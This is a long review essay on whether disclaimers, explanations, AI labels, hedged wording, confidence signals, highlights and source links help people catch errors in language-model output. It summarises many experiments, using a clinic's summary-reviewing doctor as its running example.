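Most people already know that models make mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time, and 11% said they checked when something looked wrong. Their actual behavior may differ from what they reported.

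Respondents also marked the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "AI can make mistakes" got about 1.5 likes for every dislike, and "Verify the results" got four. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, advise developers to tell people how to check results instead of repeating vague warnings. But respondents also liked reading that AI is "constantly improving", which doesn't help anyone judge an answer, so a notice's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

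Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested how a reminder to verify a language model's advice affects people's decisions. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be often wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with this reminder.

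On the logic questions, the reminder seemed to help people tell good advice from bad. When their first answer differed from the model's, people who saw the reminder switched to the model's answer 71% of the time when it was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 66% and 56% for people who had plain advice. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the ratio between the two rates improved significantly. The ratio did not improve on the jars, and the reminder did not significantly change the accuracy of people's final answers on either task.

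The reminder affected some decisions, but it barely changed how long people spent on the advice or how accurate they thought it was. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so participants could do little to verify the advice except think again. The whole session took about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a reminder that never changes. They think it may work best for new or occasional users.

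Other experiments have had mixed results on whether warnings make people more discerning. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning made invented content seem less accurate to readers but had no such effect on genuine content. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant after reading about values an AI may have, which is an improvement only if the suggestions they gave up were bad.

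A disclaimer may even reassure some readers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, and others had none. The disclaimer's format made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Some took the warning about AI as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence. This evidence is weak because people can't reliably report such influence. They rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for paragraphs that didn't have one, compared with 3.40 for paragraphs with one in bold.

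Standing warnings also become less informative as models improve. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) predicted that they would remain long after errors had fallen to a fraction of a percent, and that the remaining mistakes would surprise people more. A doctor who reads "AI can make mistakes" can't tell whether the model gets one summary in ten wrong or one in a thousand. The paper also points out that an effective disclaimer may make a user more liable for repeating a false statement about someone, because she was warned that it might be false. A deployer may therefore have a legal reason to keep a warning that doesn't help anyone find errors.

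### Explaining how the system works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) report results suggesting that people who write with AI supervise it less well when they understand it better. They had expected the opposite, which seems reasonable because research on aircraft and cars supports it.

The researchers recruited 48 people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a letter applying for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue, and they could insert one, edit it or ignore them all. They could also type instructions to steer the suggestions. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much weaker model than those of late 2026. The researchers had the software add a grammar or spelling mistake to two of every five suggestions.

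Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked. They learned that a language model generates likely continuations and that the software filters these before displaying them. They also learned how the text already in the letter affects what comes next. The listed topics for the videos don't include the assistant's mistakes.

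| Measure | Result for people who learned how the assistant worked |
|---|---|
| Questions about how it worked | More correct answers |
| Requesting, accepting and editing suggestions | No significant difference |
| Ease of use | Rated higher, but not significantly so after correction for multiple tests |
| Language errors in the finished letter, per word | More |
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake, per word | More |
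| Relevance, flow and tone of the letter | No significant difference |

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem competent, so people trusted its suggestions too much. They call this plausible but don't claim to have shown it. They also suggest that these participants may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said about them than to its spelling. People in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, so a failure to notice them is unlikely to account for the result.

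There are good reasons to doubt that the explanation did harm. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who knew how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the others. The full experiment found the opposite, which suggests that samples this small give unstable results. Fewer of the people who saw the longer video spoke English as their first language (42%, compared with 67% of the others). First language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but it could still have affected the finished letters, which also contain the writers' own mistakes.

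The participants were novices, and a careful reader could see the planted mistakes without looking anything up. The experiment can't show whether knowing how a model works would help an experienced doctor notice a missing allergy. But it is a reason not to assume that such knowledge improves review, and a clinic that explains its summariser should check whether staff then accept more errors.

### Lessons in AI literacy

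The AI Act includes a literacy duty, so it matters whether lessons about AI help people review its output. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested one such lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, how it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The other read a brief general introduction. All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

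| | After the lesson | After the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant. The lesson may still have reduced overreliance, but the sample was too small to tell. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong answers accepted to a rise of about 13.

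The increase in rejected right answers is also hard to interpret. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from four others that did not include it. If ChatGPT was right, a student who simply wanted to solve the puzzle herself counted as rejecting a right answer and could no longer give it. The lesson may have made students more eager to work alone without making them more suspicious of ChatGPT.

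Students could often tell or guess that an answer was wrong but could not correct it. Across both groups, they rejected 48% of the wrong answers but solved only 15% of those puzzles.

Longer or more practical teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) studied a two-hour workshop that taught school pupils how language models work and fail, and to add context to their requests and ask follow-up questions. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 pupils attended and 40 did not. On science tasks afterwards, 59% of those who attended asked follow-up questions, compared with 28% of those who did not. The pupils who attended also judged more accurately whether the model's responses were correct.

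This is the best result for general teaching about language models, but class timetables determined who attended, and the test took place only two days later at a single school. The workshop also combined knowledge with practice, so we can't tell which helped. A deployer is probably safer teaching the practice, because a reader can apply a habit such as asking a follow-up question to every output, even when she sees nothing suspicious.

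Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. A clinic therefore shouldn't judge an AI course by how confident its staff feel afterwards.

### Labels that mark text as AI-generated

An "AI-generated" label is useful to a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote a text, but it doesn't show whether the text is accurate. If the clinic's model gets 2% of summaries wrong and its hurried doctors get 5% wrong, a reader would be wrong to trust the labelled summaries less, even though the labels are correct.

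AI labels often make people less likely to believe what they read. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a representative sample of British adults who read the same article with or without a label, though the label had few wider effects. It also notes that earlier experiments disagreed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labels reduced trust in news headlines, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, and readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

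The exact wording of a label matters too. According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". A deployer could therefore make the same summary more or less believable by changing one word, without changing its accuracy.

Text can influence people who know AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told an AI model had written it, some were told a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. As in the marking experiment with Greek teachers, a label doesn't necessarily make people more critical.

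Labelling can also have a drawback for readers. *Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al.) found that people learned less from health messages if they knew from the start that AI had written them, but that finding out later damaged their trust in the source more. The clinic should probably label its summaries anyway, because patients may reasonably want to know, but it shouldn't count the label as a safeguard against errors.

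### Warnings about particular failures

A more specific warning helps the reader choose what to check. Suppose the locum has time to check five of the twenty statements in each summary. If she knows only that the model makes mistakes and picks five at random, she will check about a quarter of the wrong statements. If 60% of the wrong statements are among the five about the order of events, a warning about chronology lets her check that 60% in the same time.

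Experiments from two studies, neither of which involved a language model, offer some support for this. Puppart and Aru cite work by Chiang and Yin (2021), in which a short warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. The training that helped in Skitka's flight experiment also dealt with particular kinds of error.

Some evidence supports general warnings too. Puppart and Aru also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a general five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The reminder to verify worked on logic questions even though it named no particular weakness. None of these experiments compared a general warning with a specific one about the same model, so the case for specific warnings still rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

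Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* recommends checking the source whenever an AI assistant criticises a person or a piece of work, but calls this a sensible but untested precaution.

Users seem to want this kind of detail. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, some people asked which categories of answer were more reliable and how to check results quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that an ordinary user can interpret an 85% score on MMLU, a standard test for language models, and they propose plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave.

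To write such a warning, the clinic has to know where its model fails and keep that knowledge up to date. If the provider fixes the muddled chronology but the new version starts leaving out allergies, a locum who follows the old warning will check the wrong part of the summary. Even an accurate warning might lead her to read everything else less carefully, and an experiment that counted only the errors described in the warning would not detect this.

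## What accompanies each output

The locum reads the same warning about chronology on every summary, so she can't learn from it whether today's summary is wrong. The clinic could also attach information specific to each summary, such as the model's reasons, a sign of its confidence, or links to the original notes.

Any of these might help her accept more right summaries or reject more wrong ones, or might only make her trust all summaries more. Suppose she accepts 90% of right summaries and 60% of wrong ones. If seeing the model's reasons raises those figures to 95% and 75%, she has become more trusting but no better at telling right summaries from wrong ones. If links to the notes instead lead her to accept only 30% of wrong summaries and still 90% of right ones, she has become better at telling them apart. Overall accuracy can hide this difference, as it did in the experiments by Shi and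 colleagues.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

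One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% right | 5.0 points (not significant) |
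| Ranked list | 65% right (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% right | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw a single diagnosis, although the true difference could plausibly be from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

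But the formats differed in accuracy as well as presentation. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The extra correct case could raise the accuracy of radiologists who follow the advice by up to five percentage points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

The researchers checked for this in two ways, with conflicting results. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues object that this second check leaves out the cases in which the advice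 made the most difference. That is true, but those are also the cases in which the effect of the format is hardest to separate from the effect of a better diagnosis.

How often radiologists followed the advice is more informative. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for diagnoses accompanied by correct text and the second is for diagnoses accompanied by incorrect text.

| Format of the advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when it was wrong |
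|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis, which suggests that the reasoning didn't help them find errors. It may have helped them accept correct diagnoses, particularly when the accompanying text contained a mistake.

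Even these comparisons are shaky. GPT-4's reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases, and the other formats were wrong in a different number of cases, so the radiologists did not have the same errors to reject. The researchers also counted any matching diagnosis as following the advice, even if the radiologist would have reached it alone.

Radiologists who were shown ranked lists did worst when the advice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. This is a reason for clinics to be careful with lists, even though they resemble the way doctors normally reason and so might seem safest. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

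### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow an AI that is much more accurate than they are. Before chatbots became common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and noticed that the AI was much better at the task than the people. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%.

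They therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the influential words were highlighted, and for logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument.

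On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, better than the AI alone (84%) or people alone (82%). With an explanation as well, they scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly change overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to improve people's answers when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong.

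The book reviews were an exception, because people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. To benefit, they also had to find the right answer.

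Those AI systems were far weaker than today's language models, but an experiment with GPT-4o found the same pattern. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, asked 257 Chinese medical students to divide 100% among five possible diagnoses for each of 15 cases, before and after seeing the model's advice. Half the students also received reasons for the advice, which was right 73% of the time.

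| Average probability given to the correct diagnosis | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

The paper's estimates vary somewhat from place to place, but in all of them reasons help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. Based on the table's figures, reasons raise the average as long as the model is right more than about 44% of the time. They would add about six points for a model that is right 98% of the time.

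The harm fell mainly on students who could have caught the errors. When students started with the correct diagnosis and then saw wrong advice, the probability they assigned to the correct diagnosis fell from about 80% to 36% if the advice came without reasons, and to 21% if it came with them. A deployer that wants readers to follow a good model would therefore add reasons, but adding them might make a reviewer less likely to catch the model's mistakes.

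### Hedged wording

A model can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an early study of these phrases, found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of the time if it began "I'm sure it's". Phrases that sound almost interchangeable also had very different effects. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure", 68% for "I'm fairly sure" and 92% for "I'm quite sure". If a deployer leaves the choice of phrase to the model, that choice affects how often readers act on its answers.

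*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports the effects of hedged wording separately for right and wrong answers. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, and could use any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but…").

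| Participants' correct answers | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| System without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| System with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| System with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

People who saw first-person hedges caught more of the system's errors than people who saw no hedges, and were no less accurate overall when the system was right. However, people made more mistakes when a right answer was hedged. In the group with impersonal hedges, they were right 83.1% of the time when a right answer carried a hedge and 94.8% of the time when it didn't.

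The researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped because half the answers were wrong, so almost any extra suspicion would have been useful. If only 2% of the clinic's summaries contained errors, random hedging would mostly waste the locum's time. Hedges that appeared mainly on doubtful statements should do better, but this experiment didn't test them.

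People without the system did best on the questions it got wrong. About 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of people who saw the system without hedges. They were also quicker, at an estimated 1.6 minutes a question instead of 2.1. The system's answers had apparently replaced searches that worked well.

These figures suggest that, if people behaved the same way whatever the system's accuracy, the version without hedges would beat an internet search only if it was right more than about 75% of the time. First-person hedges would lower that threshold to about 58%. Today's models may well exceed both thresholds on questions like these, but a deployer can't assume that people will keep searching for themselves once they have an answer.

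First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. Companies that sell chatbots therefore have a commercial reason to avoid this wording, even though it protected readers best.

### What the model knows and what readers think it knows

The probability a model assigns to its answer contains useful information that readers don't normally see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. They showed people the model's explanation without the probability and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia, with 301 participants in total.

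In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had the models write long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words), and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". If a clinic asks its model for fuller explanations, its doctors may therefore be more satisfied with the summaries but no better at reviewing them.

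Steyvers and colleagues then simulated answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, so that "I am sure" appeared only when the internal probability was high. They did this by selecting, from answers they had already collected, those whose wording happened to match the probability. For these answers, readers' confidence was much closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

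The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had reason to doubt the one they saw. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Wording that matches the model's confidence is more promising for a reader who can act on her doubt. If the locum sees that the model is unsure about a dose, she can look up the prescription, while a patient without the notes would learn only that the dose might be wrong.

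Showing probabilities has similar limits. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, some students saw the model's advice as probabilities spread over several diagnoses, and others saw a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong and came without reasons, students who saw probabilities gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the others. When the wrong advice came with reasons, the figure for students who saw probabilities fell to 11.6%, which suggests that a persuasive explanation can undo most of the benefit of showing probabilities.

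Readers may also not know what a confidence figure means. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of displaying uncertainty about medical answers, and several participants complained that they didn't understand how the interface produced its values. The clinic would have to explain whether "80%" means that four out of five such statements are right, and check that the explanation is true.

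### Highlighting code that needs changing

Software can highlight the doubtful parts of an answer instead of rating the whole answer. For a language model, the obvious method is to highlight tokens (the words or fragments of words it generates one at a time) that the model gave a low probability, though a low probability doesn't always indicate an error. For example, dozens of names would work for a new variable in a program, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong.

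*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that a programmer was likely to change. Thirty programmers at a large technology company had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, starting from flawed code by Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model. The researchers predicted the changes by first asking other programmers, six per task, to correct the same code. They then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

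| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests the finished code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. The difference in tests passed was not statistically significant, and it is harder to interpret because the time limit cut off 70% of attempts without highlights and 44% of those with likely edits highlighted.

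Highlighting had a clearer effect on what programmers changed. They changed about 65% of the tokens likely to be edited when these were highlighted, and 47% when they weren't. Highlighting improbable tokens hardly affected whether programmers changed them (26% with highlighting, 23% without). Programmers seem to have ignored highlights that made no sense to them. One participant described these as noise that appeared every two or three lines, and another said they marked code that was already correct.

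In one task, the code added an unwanted zero to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted only that zero, while the probability method highlighted ordinary words such as "if" and "return". Deleting the zero was enough to pass the researchers' tests, but the code would still fail in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who had the zero highlighted missed that case, about as many as in the other groups, so the highlighting didn't help them find the remaining error.

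The likely-edit method benefited from other people's earlier corrections of exactly the same text, which no deployer would have for new code. The clinic could try something similar by recording which kinds of sentence its doctors change in the summaries. If they often correct the order of events, it could highlight the dates. But this record would contain only the errors doctors had noticed, so it would rarely draw attention to a missing allergy.

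### Sources beside the answer

Readers can compare an answer with the sources it links to. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested sources and explanations separately and together. In August 2024, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was wrong on half the questions. Participants could open any links it gave but were asked not to search for themselves.

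| What came with Theta's answer | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations increased agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong, as in the earlier experiments. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of that reduction.

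Whether a deployer should show links without explanations depends on how often the model is wrong. If participants' behaviour stayed the same, links alone would give better overall accuracy only when Theta was wrong more than about 43% of the time. For a more accurate model, links with an explanation would do better, at least if all errors were equally harmful. A reviewer whose main job is to catch rare and dangerous mistakes might still be better off with links alone.

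Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions, taking them from books of surprising facts and keeping only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Without links or explanations, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The locum would probably find a missing allergy easier to judge than a surprising fact about water in the lungs. The study's links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which a deployer can't take for granted.

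Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, participants were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it didn't. Even with a contradiction, then, they accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time. This comparison is based on only three questions. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight such contradictions, though better models will probably produce fewer of them.

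### Whether readers open the links

In that experiment, 189 of the 308 participants opened no source links, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had them. In a smaller study by the same researchers, where participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate of opening sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. People may check more when somebody is watching, so a short demonstration to a manager is poor evidence of how often doctors check sources when alone.

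Opening a source was associated with better answers:

| | Opened a source | Had links but didn't open them | Had no links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when Theta was right | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| Right when Theta was wrong | 37.0% | 24.2% | 19.5% |

People chose whether to open a source, so more careful participants may account for some of this difference. Answering took 2.1 minutes when people opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. In the theory of verification cost described earlier, an extra minute is a good reason to skip the check. Even people who opened a source were wrong on most of the questions Theta got wrong. They may not have found the relevant line, or not understood that it contradicted the answer.

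Surveys are likely to overstate how much people check sources. In the study of hedged wording, about two thirds of answers came from people who said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources, but the software recorded a click on only about a third. Some participants may have counted reading the list of links. One wrote that they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. A deployer that wants to know whether its readers use citations should record clicks as well as ask.

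Links can also affect people who never open them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found an answer more credible just because it had sources, and the researchers warn that useless links might make a wrong answer look trustworthy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, broken or irrelevant links made some participants realize that the model might have invented its answer, but this warning reaches only people who try the links.

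The clinic can make checking much easier than these experiments did. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that readers caught far more errors in a medical summary when it had links, which took them straight to the relevant passage in the notes. Theta's links opened whole web pages, which readers then had to search. The results may also differ because Kambhamettu and colleagues asked their readers about the passages that were wrong. But if the clinic has to choose, it should probably pay for links that go to the right line before it pays for longer explanations.

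### Facts missing from the source

Sometimes even a relevant passage isn't enough to check an answer. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question asking which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and shows a paragraph about the film that names her. To see that the answer is wrong, the reader has to know that Vikander is Swedish, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

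The researchers tested this with 95 online participants, who each judged ten answers from a small, older language model. Seven answers were right and three were wrong. Some participants saw only the passage that contained the answer, and others also saw a second passage with the missing fact.

| Participants agreed with the model | Without the missing fact | With the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 89% | 88% |
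| When it was wrong | 61% | 47% |

The extra passage helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones, which is the result the clinic wants. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the increase was not statistically significant, partly because so few answers were wrong. People also felt more confident in their judgements, including the mistaken ones. Highlighting the important sentences did not reduce overreliance or overconfidence.

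Goyal and colleagues took the missing facts from a dataset that already links each question to the passages needed to answer it. A real system would have to work out what each reader doesn't know. For the locum, the missing fact might be that another doctor changed the prescription last week. If the software chose the wrong facts, it would give her more to read without helping her.

Original material can also improve a reader's judgement without revealing a particular error. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, radiologists did slightly better when they saw the patient's history, which contained information that the X-ray didn't. The model's explanation adds no facts about the patient unless it draws on something the reader hasn't seen.

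### Comparing the aids

Few researchers have tested different kinds of aid on the same questions. Bo and colleagues did so with three interventions: reminding people to verify the model's advice, highlighting its uncertain parts, and leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the rest. The interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, which suggests that people also rejected correct advice. None gave people new evidence to check the advice against.

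This table shows the effect of each aid relative to the same output without it. The exceptions are the reasoning and the ranked list, which are compared with a single diagnosis.

| What accompanies the output | Effect on right outputs | Effect on wrong outputs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written explanation | Readers accept more | Readers usually accept more | Fairly strong: several experiments agree, with an exception where errors were easy to spot |
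| Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists | May accept slightly more | No clear difference | Weak: only four wrong cases, and the model's accuracy varied with the format |
| A ranked list of diagnoses | Accept slightly fewer | Accept far more | Weak: the same experiment, with the same confound |
| A longer explanation | More trust | More trust | Moderate: tested with three models, but measured confidence, not decisions |
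| Hedged wording | Accept fewer of the answers that carry a hedge | Reject more | Moderate: 404 people, but hedges placed at random and half the answers wrong |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Readers better at recognising them | Readers better at recognising them, but no better at finding the right answer | Moderate: simulated from existing answers |
| Highlights on improbable code | Little effect | Little effect | Weak: 30 programmers and an old model |
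| Highlights on code likely to need editing | More left unchanged | More changed | Weak: the same 30 programmers, with highlights based on earlier corrections of the same code |
| Links to accurate web pages | Accept slightly more | Reject more | Moderate: 308 people, most of whom never opened a link |
| Background facts missing from the source | No change | Reject more | Weak to moderate: 95 people, an old model and a dataset that already identified the missing facts |

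## Whether careful review lasts

Links to the right line of the notes may help the locum catch a wrong dose today, but the clinic also needs her to catch one next spring, after she has read thousands of summaries. Most experiments on review last no more than a few hours, so they can't show whether she will still catch a wrong dose by then.

Her reviewing could get worse for three reasons. Her attention may drift if she almost never finds an error. She may run out of time if the model produces more text than she can read. Or she may lose the skill to recognise an error because she no longer writes summaries herself. The clinic needs to know which of these is happening, because a break can restore her attention but not her skill, and a refresher course doesn't give her more time.

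### Attention when errors are rare

The evidence on attention mostly predates language models. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and argues that checking very accurate output may therefore cost more than checking less accurate output. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. People who supervise AI agents report a similar problem, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue". They answer so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them. None of this research measures how the share of errors a reader catches changes over months of reviewing text.

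A falling catch rate wouldn't prove that attention had failed, either. *Counting the Bandages* models a perfectly disciplined worker who checks each draft only for as long as checking is worth the time. If a draft contains an error, she takes *k* minutes on average to find it, and the chance that she still hasn't found it decays exponentially. With *e* as the share of drafts that are wrong, she should spend this long on each one:

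minutes of checking = *k* × ln(*e* / *e*₀), where *e*₀ = *k* / (cost of a missed error − cost of a repair)

Both costs are in minutes. If *e* is below *e*₀, she shouldn't check at all. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it costs ten hours, so *e*₀ is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| Drafts wrong before checking | Time worth spending per draft | Errors caught | Drafts wrong after checking |
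|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

The share of errors the worker catches falls from 92% to 58%, even though she is doing what she should. A better model saves her time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the model is good enough to leave unchecked.

A locum can miss errors if she thinks the model is more accurate than it is. In the paper's experiment, an AI reviewer was given an error rate for the drafts that was a tenth of the true rate. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment involved no people, but a locum who hasn't seen an error for weeks could easily underestimate the error rate too.

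### Time when drafts multiply

The evidence on time comes directly from work with language models. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to a company figure that Kwa (2026) discusses. He points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But if a team's daily code output grew that much and people still read all of it at the old pace, an hour of daily review would become eight.

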